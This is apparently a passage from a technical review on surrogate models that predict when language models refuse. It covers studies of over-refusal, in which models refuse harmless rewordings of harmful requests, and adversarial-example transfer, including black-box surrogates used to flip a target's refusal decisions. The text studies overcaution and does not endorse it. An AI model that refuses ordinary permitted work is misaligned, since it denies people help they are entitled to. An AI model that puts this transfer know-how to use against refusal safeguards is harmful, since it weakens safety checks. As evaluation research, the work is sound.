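Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) report the opposite mismatch in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. A Llama model they had trained only to refuse harmful requests also refused all of these harmless versions.

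A classifier can score any prompt without querying the target, but the resulting distances from the boundary depend on the classifier and on the units. For example, refusal probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but their log-odds differ by 2.3, slightly more than the log-odds of 0.5 and 0.9 do.

Researchers with access to the target's hidden states can measure how far a prompt lies along a direction that separates refused prompts from answered ones, but this direction differs between kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a direction for each of 11 groups of refusals. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the directions for requests that the model could not carry out or that lacked information. A single direction therefore does not measure distance well for all kinds of refusal.

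One experiment compared three scales on the same prompts. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, put an emotional first-person statement in front of each request and left the task unchanged. They measured the prompt's position along an internal refusal direction, the share of full replies that were refusals, and a first-token margin:

M(x) = log(probability of a refusal token) − log(probability of a compliance token)

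Each probability is a sum over a fixed list of tokens that could begin the reply. The emotional statement moved harmless requests towards refusal on all three scales. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 17.2% to 21.4%, and Qwen3 8B's from 6.3% to 22.9%. Harmful requests did not shift consistently.

A higher M did not always come with more refusals. When the researchers pushed Llama's hidden states in a random direction, M rose by 0.30 but refusals fell from 17.2% to 15.6%. That fall is only about two prompts and may be chance.

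### When a small error changes the prediction

The boundary itself is defined by refusal probability, so that is the natural scale for studying disagreements. Suppose the surrogate's score equals the target's refusal probability plus an error:

s(x) = p(x) + e(x)

Suppose also that the surrogate has to predict the target's majority decision and that its threshold is one half. The two disagree only if p(x) and s(x) lie on opposite sides of one half, so the error has to span both margins:

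|e(x)| = |p(x) − ½| + |s(x) − ½|

If the target refuses a prompt 90% of the time, the surrogate's estimate of that probability must be off by at least 0.4 for it to predict an answer. In general, the two models can disagree only on prompts where the target's refusal probability is no further from 0.5 than the size of the surrogate's error. In *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) use this inequality to show how quickly classifiers that apply a threshold to an estimated probability approach the best possible classifier as the data grow.

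The inequality also gives an estimate of how often disagreements happen. If the error is +0.1 on every prompt, the surrogate disagrees with the target on the prompts whose p(x) lies between 0.4 and 0.5. If the error is −0.1, it disagrees on those between 0.5 and 0.6. Let f be the density of prompts at the boundary, meaning the share of prompts per unit of refusal probability. Each band then contains about 0.1 · f of the prompts. As long as the errors are small and unrelated to p(x), averaging over errors of different sizes gives

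disagreement rate ≈ f · average |e|

For example, if 2% of prompts have a refusal probability between 0.45 and 0.55, f is 0.2. With an average error of 0.1, the surrogate will disagree with the target's majority decision on about 2% of prompts.

Such disagreements lower measured agreement only slightly when a tester compares predictions with single replies. If the target refuses a prompt 55% of the time, the wrong prediction matches 45% of replies, compared with 55% for the right one. When the refusal probability is p, a wrong prediction lowers the expected match rate on that prompt by |2p − 1|, which averages 0.1 over the band from 0.4 to 0.5. In the example, if every error lowers the match rate on its prompt by 0.1, the surrogate's overall agreement is only 0.2 percentage points below the ceiling.

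Prompts may be unevenly distributed around the boundary. Audibert and Tsybakov assume that the share of cases whose probability is within t of one half, excluding those at exactly one half, is at most C · t^α, for constants C and α. Under this assumption, halving the surrogate's largest error halves the upper limit on disagreements if α = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if α = 2. If no prompt has a refusal probability within some distance of one half, a surrogate whose errors are all smaller than that distance will never disagree with the majority decision.

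### How many prompts lie near the boundary

Larsen's repeated queries to four small models give a rough value for f. When partial replies counted as either refusals or compliance, the majority label applied to fewer than 16 of the 20 replies for about 5% of prompts. The target refused these prompts between 25% and 75% of the time, and dividing 5% by the width of that range (0.5) gives an f of about 0.1. With this f, a surrogate with an average error of 0.1 would disagree with the majority decision on about 1% of prompts.

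Real surrogates have done much worse than that. The BERT classifier that Reuter and Schulze trained in 2023 disagreed with ChatGPT on 24% of questions. If ChatGPT was about as consistent as Larsen's models, most of these disagreements must have come from errors of at least 0.25 on questions that ChatGPT nearly always answered or nearly always refused. Even if ChatGPT varied more, small errors could explain most of the disagreements only if the share of prompts near the boundary were several times larger.

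The share of prompts near the boundary also depends on the topic. On copyright, where Larsen found the least consistent replies, the majority label applied to fewer than 16 replies for 89% of prompts when partial replies counted as a separate label.

It is hard to predict from a prompt's surface features whether the target's replies will vary. Larsen did so with an AUC of 0.73, using features such as word length, sentence count and the number of alarming words. Replies tended to be more consistent for prompts with words such as "bomb" or "kill" and less consistent for prompts with several sentences.

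### Confident errors on clear prompts

The estimate of disagreements assumes that the surrogate's errors are small and unrelated to how the target treats a prompt. Both assumptions fail when the surrogate relies on different features than the target does. Suppose a surrogate scores prompts by how harmful they sound and gives the harmless filing-cabinet request a score of 0.02. If the target always refuses that request, the error is −0.98. The inequality still holds, but it no longer limits disagreements to prompts near the boundary, because no prompt has a margin above 0.5.

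Xue and colleagues explain how a target can come to refuse such requests. Refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals, and those requests also contain harmless material, such as "Can you help me" or a mention of office documents. The model can learn to associate this material with refusal too.

In a test of this, GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions at three levels, each less similar to the original. A Llama 3 model was then trained on harmful requests with refusals and on ordinary instructions with helpful answers. It refused 71.4% of the harmless versions, 70.6% of the closest rewordings, 64.3% of the next level and 45.4% of the most distant. In the filing-cabinet example, the second level drops the word "legally", which arguably makes the request more suspicious, yet the model refused rewordings at this level less often than closer ones.

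The most distant rewordings also left out details such as the filing cabinet, so similarity was not the only thing that changed. However, hidden states in a Llama 2 model were also consistent with an effect of similarity. In those states, the harmless test questions that the model refused were closer to the harmless versions of its training requests than the questions it answered were. These models had unusually narrow training and refused far more than a commercial chatbot would, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

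A feature can also be missing from the surrogate's input. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to rate texts for offensiveness under instructions that varied in how strictly they required an answer. Models tended to refuse more when the instructions did not force an answer, with Llama 2 13B refusing 74% of the time. Instructions made almost no difference when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A surrogate that receives only the text to be rated could not predict this effect. Similarly, a surrogate trained on plainly worded requests might treat an emotional opening as irrelevant, though such an opening made Qwen3 8B more than three times as likely to refuse harmless requests.

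### Models predicting their own refusals

Gondil's study of models predicting their own refusals also shows how accuracy changes near the boundary. It used 300 requests on ten topics, including weapons, fraud and self-harm, and each request had two paraphrases. Each model predicted whether it would refuse each of the 900 wordings, and Gondil grouped the requests by how often the model actually refused them.

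| Share of replies that refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| All requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

Accuracy was between 56% and 79% on the requests that a model refused only part of the time. There were 75 such requests for GPT-5.2, 32 to 38 for each Claude model and 18 for Llama.

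Much of this drop follows from arithmetic. If a model refuses one of three wordings, a predictor that makes the same prediction for all three can be right on at most two, or 67%. GPT-5.2 scored close to this limit. The Claude models scored 75% to 79%, so they must sometimes have made different predictions for different wordings and usually got the difference right. The lower accuracy is therefore not good evidence that models understand their own behaviour less well near the boundary. Each wording received only one reply, so differences between wordings could also be due to chance.

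With three replies per request, the measured refusal rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The finding that almost no requests had a rate between 40% and 60% therefore does not support Gondil's conclusion that models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous. One question about the chemistry of explosives had a measured rate of 50%, which requires an even number of usable replies.

Three replies can also make an ambiguous request look clear. If a model has a 50% chance of refusing each time, all three replies will match in a quarter of cases. Larsen's 20 replies per prompt are better evidence. They support a similar conclusion for blunt harmful requests, few of which lie near the boundary, but not for requests involving copyright.

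Claude Sonnet 4's predictions were wrong for 20.7% of the "likely harmful" requests and 9.0% of the "borderline" ones. There were twice as many borderline requests, so the two groups had similar numbers of errors, about 31 and 27 of the 63 total. Sonnet 4 refused almost none of the borderline requests, so nearly all of those 27 errors must have been predicted refusals of requests that it consistently answered, which are far from the boundary. Llama made this kind of mistake more often, with wrong predictions for 31% of the wordings of requests that it consistently answered.

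These models may have based their predictions partly on how harmful a request sounded. The model's own harm rating was the best predictor of its errors, though the correlation was modest (0.27). Of Sonnet 4's 63 errors, 60 were false alarms, which would fit a model that identifies a request as risky and then answers it anyway. GPT-5.2's errors were more balanced, with 45 false alarms and 55 missed refusals.

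The difficult topics also differed between models. The Claude models were right about hate speech at least 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.2% for GPT-5.2. A list of topics on which a surrogate needs extra checking for one target model may therefore not apply to another.

### Paraphrases with different outcomes

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* examines prompts close to each refused prompt. It generates five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts from three collections designed to test over-refusal. Each paraphrase had to pass three automatic checks: a sentence similarity of at least 0.60, enough change in the characters used, and a mid-range score from a group of safety classifiers. About 10,000 prompts remained. The paper tested nine models on them at temperature zero and identified refusals by searching for stock phrases.

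The study compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model answered. It calculates a confusion score from differences in the model's representations of individual words, in the probabilities the model assigns to those words, and in how predictable each whole prompt is to the model. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75.

| Model | Prompts refused | Average confusion score | Confusion rate |
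|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, yet their confusion rates differ by a factor of about 100. The study cites this as evidence that Qwen's boundary is far more consistent. But much of the difference comes from the cut-off. Each model's scores vary by only 0.03 to 0.04 around their average, so Mistral's average of just below 0.75 puts nearly half of its refused prompts over the cut-off, while Qwen's average of 0.67 puts almost none over it. A higher score also means that the model processes the refused prompt and its answered neighbours more differently, which doesn't necessarily make the contradiction more serious. The share of paraphrase groups with mixed decisions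 would be more useful to someone building a surrogate.

The study also compares types of paraphrase, using Mistral 7B as an example. Mistral refused 9.8% of the riskier-looking paraphrases and 4.2% of the low-risk ones that stayed close to the original wording. Among the refused prompts, the confusion rate was 28% (5 of 18) for the riskier-looking group and 59% (19 of 32) for the low-risk group. According to the study, refusals of low-risk paraphrases are therefore more likely to contradict nearby answers, but samples this small are weak support for a general pattern.

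Confusion scores varied widely even when a refused prompt and its answered neighbours had a sentence similarity above 0.9. A surrogate that relies on the kind of sentence representations used to measure that similarity will give near-duplicates almost the same score, so it will usually misclassify one of them when the target refuses one and answers the other.

### Collecting examples near the boundary

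A surrogate may also fail near the boundary because it has seen too few prompts there. Three projects collected prompts near the boundary to train language models to refuse more selectively. None of them trained a surrogate or measured its fidelity, but they show how to find these prompts and how much training on them can help.

*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* uses the target model's hidden states to search for harmless prompts that the model refuses. It collects harmless prompts that several models refuse, then computes the direction in the hidden states from harmful prompts to these over-refused ones. From a large pool of harmless but alarming prompts, it selects those whose shift from a harmful original best matches that direction. The final benchmark combines the selections for several models. Llama 2 7B refused 6.0% of the English prompts in the original pool and 61.3%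 of those selected. For Llama 2 70B, the rate rose from 5.6% to 35.8%.

The selection worked much less well for some other models. DeepSeek-R1 8B's refusal rate, for example, rose only from 1.6% to 2.1%. Prompts near one model's boundary can be far from another's, so anyone building a surrogate should look for prompts near their own target's boundary. A refusal rate of 61.3% also doesn't prove that the model refuses each prompt about half the time, since it could always refuse some prompts and always answer the others.

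The paper then used these prompts to train models to refuse less. On a separate set of 1,000 prompts, Llama 2's refusal rate fell from 76.5% to 75.1% with randomly chosen training prompts and to 73.8% with the selected ones. Qwen 2.5's rate fell from 52.3% to 50.8% with random prompts and to 49.5% with selected ones. For both models, the selected prompts lowered the refusal rate by only 1.3 percentage points more than the random ones.

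Xue and colleagues found a much larger effect from closely matched examples. They trained Llama 3 to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, using either about 22,000 general instructions or just 248 examples based on harmless versions of the harmful requests. With the general instructions, the model refused an average of 90% of harmless prompts over five benchmarks, including 96% of school mathematics problems. With the 248 matched examples, it refused an average of 29%, including only 1% of the mathematics problems. However, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 0.5% to 4.4%, averaged over three benchmarks.

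López-Ávila and colleagues used a generator to write a harmful paraphrase and a harmless counterpart on the same topic for each harmful political prompt in their training data. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless counterparts to the more than 32,000 harmful prompts used to train Qwen3 8B made the model much more selective on 1,539 prompt pairs from a separate source.

| Share refused | Without harmless counterparts | With harmless counterparts |
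|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 91.88% | 87.72% |
| Harmless prompts | 32.94% | 4.16% |

The extra training removed about 443 mistaken refusals but also removed 64 correct ones. The pairs probably helped because the two prompts in each pair share a topic, so the model could not separate them by topic alone. Training a surrogate on such pairs would require labeling them with the target's own decisions, including its mistaken refusals.

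An outsider without access to hidden states can use the surrogate to score a large pool of prompts, send the target those with scores near one half, and retrain the surrogate on the replies. This concentrates queries where the surrogate is uncertain but misses prompts that it classifies wrongly with high confidence. Some queries should therefore go to randomly chosen prompts and to types of prompt missing from the training data. Agreement rates measured on prompts chosen this way also need to be corrected for their unusual mix.

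### Matching the remedy to the cause

A surrogate can make errors near the refusal boundary because the large model's own refusals vary, because the surrogate was trained on too few examples near the boundary, or because it relies on the wrong features. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a few extra queries and training runs can usually suggest which one is responsible.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What helps |
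|---|---|---|
| The target varies | It sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same prompt | Several queries per prompt |
| Too few nearby examples | Surrogates trained with different random seeds make different predictions | More training prompts near the boundary |
| Wrong or missing features | The target is consistent, and the surrogates agree with each other but not with it | Better inputs, or abstention |

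Repeated queries give better labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, with replies pooled over four temperatures, Larsen found that the majority of three replies matched the majority of all 20 on 95.1% of prompts, compared with 92.5% for one reply, 96.3% for five and 97.8% for ten. Prompts close to the boundary need many more replies. If the target refuses a prompt 60% of the time, it takes about 65 replies to have a 95% chance that the majority is a refusal. Repeats are most useful in the test set, where they show whether a disagreement is a real mistake or a near tie.

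More examples near the boundary will not help if the surrogate's input leaves out what separates refused requests from answered ones, such as the system prompt or an earlier message.

Abstention means sending some prompts to the target or to a person instead of making a prediction. The usual rule is to abstain when the score is within some distance τ of one half. If every error is smaller than τ, this rule removes all disagreements with the target's majority decision, because a disagreement requires an error larger than the score's distance from one half.

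In Gondil's data, the benefit of dropping low-confidence predictions varied by model. Dropping every prediction below the highest confidence rating removed about 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions and about two-thirds of its errors. For GPT-5.2, the same rule removed 13% of predictions but only 20% of errors, and accuracy was 89.8% on the remaining predictions, compared with 88.9% on the full set. If a system used the target's actual reply for every dropped prediction, overall accuracy would be about 98.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 91.1% for GPT-5.2.

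Abstaining based only on the surrogate's score cannot prevent errors that the surrogate makes with high confidence. For those, the rule must use some other property of the prompt. For example, a surrogate trained on short English requests could pass every long document and every non-English prompt to the target, whatever its score.

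## What transferred adversarial examples show about shared boundaries

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a stop sign as a yield sign. The altered picture is an adversarial example, and it transfers if it also misleads a second model. Adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained image classifiers, which suggests that the classifiers' boundaries are close together. A transfer test might therefore show how well a surrogate matches its target on inputs that an ordinary test leaves out. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers and mathematical proofs, so it helps show what a transfer test could prove about refusals, but not how often adversarial examples would transfer.

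### What a transfer rate measures

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) distinguishes non-targeted transfer, in which both models' labels change, from targeted transfer, in which both models also give the same new label. When the models can only refuse or answer, the two kinds of transfer are the same, because there is only one other label.

Suppose a surrogate S and a target T choose between two possible decisions and agree on an input x. If an altered version x′ reverses the surrogate's decision, it also reverses the target's exactly when S(x′) = T(x′). The transfer rate is therefore the surrogate's fidelity on inputs altered until the surrogate's decision changed. An ordinary fidelity score measures agreement on different inputs, so neither score determines the other.

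The transfer rate depends on which altered images are counted. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) uses the stricter rule, counting an altered image only if both models classified the original correctly and the alteration misled the surrogate. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) reports the share of all altered images that the target misclassifies. Suppose a tester alters 1,000 images, 900 of which both models originally classified correctly. The alteration misleads the surrogate on 600 of those 900, and the target on 300 of those 600. The target also misclassifies 110 of the other 400 altered images. The transfer rate is then 50% (300 of 600) by the first rule and 41% (410 of 1,000) by the second.

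*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) also reports how often two models give the same wrong label, counting only images that both misclassify. This leaves out every failed transfer, so the figure can be high even when transfer is rare. The models tended to give the same wrong label even though there were 1,000 labels, which would be unlikely by chance. For refusals, the figure would always be 100%, because there are only two labels (refuse or comply) and two models that are both wrong must give the same one.

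### Two lines in a plane

Two classifiers can share a weakness even when their boundaries differ. Suppose each prompt has a score u, and the target refuses when u > 0 while the surrogate refuses when u > 1. If ordinary prompts are spread evenly between u = −2 and u = 2, the two models disagree on a quarter of them. An attack that lowers u by 3 moves every prompt that both models refused to between u = −2 and u = −1, where both answer, so its transfer rate is 100%.

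In a second example, the target refuses when u + v > 0 and the surrogate refuses when u − v > 0. All ordinary prompts lie on the line v = 0, where both rules reduce to u > 0, so the two models agree on 100% of them. From the point (1, 0), the shortest path across the surrogate's boundary passes through (0.5, 0.5). At (0.4, 0.6) the surrogate answers, but the target still refuses. Moving farther in that direction leaves u + v at 1, so the target never answers and the transfer rate is zero.

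Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, give a similar example and also prove that a shared direction always exists for linear classifiers that separate the same data correctly. It runs at right angles to the line that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. In the second example this direction is straight to the left, and a point starting at (1, 0) crosses both boundaries when u falls below 0. This route is about 40% longer than the diagonal one, so a tester who looks only for the smallest alteration would miss it. The two boundaries share this weakness even though they are at right angles to each other.

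### The first measurements

Papernot and colleagues tested whether an outsider could mislead a classifier by seeing only its labels. Their target was a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, with a reported accuracy of 94.97%. They trained two surrogates on synthetic images that the target had labelled. One set of images started from 150 public test digits and the other from 100 digits the researchers drew themselves.

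| Starting images | Surrogate's accuracy | Altered images that the target misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 150 public test digits | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 hand-drawn digits | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The second surrogate was a poor copy of the target. Both models were right on at most 67% of ordinary digits and both were wrong on at most about 5%, so they agreed on no more than about 72%. Yet nearly four in five of the images altered to mislead the surrogate also misled the target.

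Papernot and colleagues concluded that a surrogate's accuracy and its transfer rate are not strongly correlated. They based this on three surrogates for a traffic-sign classifier, of which the least accurate transferred at least as well as the others. Their results on digits suggest a closer relationship. Across nine surrogate designs, accuracy ranged from 69% to 83% and transfer from 43% to 76%, and the correlation between them works out at about 0.88. Better copies may well transfer better, other things being equal, but a transfer rate cannot be converted into a fidelity score.

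Tramèr and colleagues examined the boundaries more directly by searching, for each digit image, for alterations at right angles to one another that each misled a network. They found 44.28 on average, and 24.87 of these also misled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the alterations misled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, they found an average of 15.18 alterations that misled the first, of which 2.24 also misled the second. A digit image has 784 pixels, so it can be altered in 784 independent directions, and even the first pair of networks shared a weakness in only a small fraction of them.

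They also measured how far an image could move in a given direction before a model's label changed. In the direction that misled the first network, that network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. The alterations had a size of 5, so they went well past both boundaries. Training the second network to resist adversarial examples widened the gap to 0.63, which was still too small to prevent transfer.

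For most pairs of models, the gap between boundaries was also smaller than the distance to the boundary when measured in random directions and toward an image from another class. This is stronger evidence of similar boundaries than a transfer rate, because it includes directions not chosen to mislead a model. But it covers only three directions per image, and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) shows that the distance to a single network's boundary varies with direction.

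### Strength, method and direction

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived what transfer depends on when alterations are small. A model's gradient at an input is the direction in which its error rises fastest. If an alteration follows the surrogate's gradient, then

increase in the target's error ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where ε is the size of the alteration, ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient, and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

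For two linear classifiers, an alteration of size ε changes the target's decision when ε · cos θ is larger than the input's distance from the target's boundary. If that distance is 1 and cos θ is 0.25, an alteration of size 3 fails to transfer and one of size 5 succeeds. A transfer rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the size of the alterations.

Larger alterations can transfer much more often. For one surrogate in the study by Papernot and colleagues, the transfer rate was 22% when each pixel could change by a quarter of its full range and 85% when it could change by half. As the alterations grew, the MetaMind classifier began to label most digits as 4 or 8. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from damage to the image rather than from a shared boundary. Applying random changes of the same size would help a tester tell these two causes apart. In *Delving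 into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, random noise was much less effective than alterations computed from a model.

How often alterations transfer also depends on the method used to compute them. In *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019), Adam, Smirnov and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers of the same design. Alterations computed by one method transferred 27% to 31% of the time, and those computed by another only 4% to 5%. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) suggests that the methods best at misleading the first network may produce the alterations that transfer least.

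Agreement between two models is the same whichever is the surrogate, but transfer can be much higher in one direction, and a single agreement score cannot then predict both transfer rates. In the formula, the angle is the same both ways, but the length of the gradient depends on which model is the target. Adam and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights but gave one much longer gradients than the other. In one set of pairs, alterations made for the network with short gradients misled the other 78% of the time, compared with 28% in the reverse direction. The networks were 98.4% and 99.0% accurate on average, so they must have agreed on about 97% of ordinary digits or more.

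The surrogate's training also affects how well adversarial examples transfer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that they transferred better from classifiers trained to resist them than from standard ones. Demontis and colleagues compared simpler and more complex versions of several kinds of classifier on handwritten digits and Android malware. The simpler versions usually made better surrogates because their errors changed more smoothly and depended less on the particular training sample. A high transfer rate can therefore reflect a surrogate's smoothness as well as its resemblance to the target.

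Charles and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that alterations made for more complex models are more likely to transfer. However, their proofs allow alterations of any size, whereas Demontis and colleagues compared models using alterations of fixed sizes. Charles and colleagues also compared different types of model, rather than simpler and more complex versions of the same type.

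### Shared features without copying

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an explanation for why separately trained models have the same weaknesses. Images contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that help to predict the correct label. These patterns are fragile because a tiny alteration to the image can reverse them. The same alterations will mislead two models that learn the same patterns.

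They tested this on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 photographs.

1. **Alter the training images.** They changed each image slightly so that a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, for example "dog" for a picture of a cat.
2. **Relabel them.** They gave each altered image the wrong label, so that to a person the whole training set looked mislabelled.
3. **Train a new network and test it on normal images.** The new network saw only the altered images in training, and the test used ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

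When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly. It still scored 43.7% when every image in a category received the same wrong label, which made the visible content consistently misleading. Guessing would score 10%, and a normally trained network scored 95.3%. The new network must have learned real information about the categories from patterns that people could not see.

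Ilyas and colleagues then trained networks of five designs on the relabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples transferred most often to the designs that learned most from these images. This supports the idea that transfer comes from shared fragile features, though the researchers note that adversarial examples can have other causes.

Models can learn the same features from similar data without one copying the other. Demontis and colleagues trained their digit-recognition surrogates on separate images, using the correct labels rather than the target's outputs. Alterations made to fool these surrogates still transferred to the target, even when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. A transfer test on refusals would therefore need a second surrogate, trained on another chatbot's decisions, as a control, just as an agreement test does.

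### Testing the two inferences

The surrogate trained from hand-drawn digits shows that a high transfer rate does not require high fidelity. It agreed with its target on at most about 72% of ordinary digits but had a transfer rate of nearly 79%.

Two models can agree on almost all ordinary inputs even when few adversarial examples transfer between them. Adam and colleagues showed this by training pairs of digit classifiers to keep their gradients at right angles. In the five pairs whose accuracy they report, each network classified about 99% of test digits correctly, so the two agreed on about 98% or more. In a larger group of pairs trained the same way, only 12% to 13% of adversarial alterations transferred, less than half the rate for ordinary pairs.

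The same study shows where the gradient formula fails. When two networks' gradients point in nearly opposite directions, the formula predicts that an alteration made against one network should make the other more confident in the correct label. But 44% to 49% of such alterations transferred. The alterations were unusually large, and a gradient describes a model's behavior only very close to an input.

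Tramèr and colleagues constructed a case in which adversarial examples do not transfer because two models rely on different features. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can multiply pixel values together, to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of the small alterations that misled one model transferred to the other. They then changed two central pixels in every image so that their values had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The quadratic model could now identify the digit perfectly by multiplying the two pixels, but the linear model could not. Small alterations still misled each model, but they no longer transferred.

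Similarly, a refusal surrogate could learn to use alarming words as a shortcut. Rewording a request without changing its purpose could then reverse the surrogate's decision but not the large model's.

High fidelity guarantees transfer if the fidelity test includes enough inputs altered to mislead the surrogate. Suppose these altered inputs make up a share q of the test inputs, and the models disagree on a share d of all test inputs. Even if every disagreement falls on an altered input, at most d/q of the altered inputs can fail to transfer. With d = 2% and q = 20%, at least 90% must transfer. With the same d and q = 1%, there is no guarantee, and q is close to zero in an ordinary test set.

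### From perfect copies to imperfect ones

A surrogate that is functionally equivalent to the target gives the same output for every possible input, so any alteration that causes an error in one model causes the same error in the other.

This holds for changes to the input but not for changes to a model's internal states. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) proves this with two networks that compute exactly the same function, but where one network's hidden states are a rotated version of the other's. If the rotation is random, the change to hidden states that most harms the first network is as likely to help the second as to harm it, and its average effect on the second is zero. With 1,000 hidden dimensions, its typical effect on the second is about 2.5% as large as its effect on the first. So when a change to hidden states fails to transfer, that does not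 show that the two models make different decisions.

The same pattern appeared in ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Alterations to the images misled the other networks about as often as the network they were made for, or slightly less often. Alterations to the hidden states transferred much less.

For models that are similar but not equivalent, *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) derives a minimum transfer rate:

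transfer rate ≥ 1 − 2κ / γ²

Here γ is the margin by which the altered input receives the intended label in an ideal case, and κ is an upper limit on the average divergence in predictions. If κ is 0.02, the guaranteed rate is 84% for a margin of 0.5 but 0% for a margin of 0.2. An alteration that barely crosses the boundary is therefore not guaranteed to transfer, even between similar models.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a different bound, which also includes a term for the discrepancy between surrogate and target. If that discrepancy is large or unknown, success against the surrogate guarantees little about success against the target. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) proves that for some learning tasks, no attacker within certain computing limits can produce transferable examples,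 so there can be no transfer to measure.

Comparing models' internals has not reliably predicted whether adversarial examples will transfer between them. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) compared many image networks using a standard measure of how similarly they represent the same inputs, and found scores from 0.32 to 0.57. For some types of alteration, a decision tree predicted transfer rates with a reported accuracy of over 90%, but the results varied between subsets of the data.

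For refusals, Gupta and colleagues found that transfer between models that accept both text and images ranged from 0% to 100%. With so much variation between pairs of models, an auditor cannot assume a surrogate will respond to changes in a prompt as its target does.
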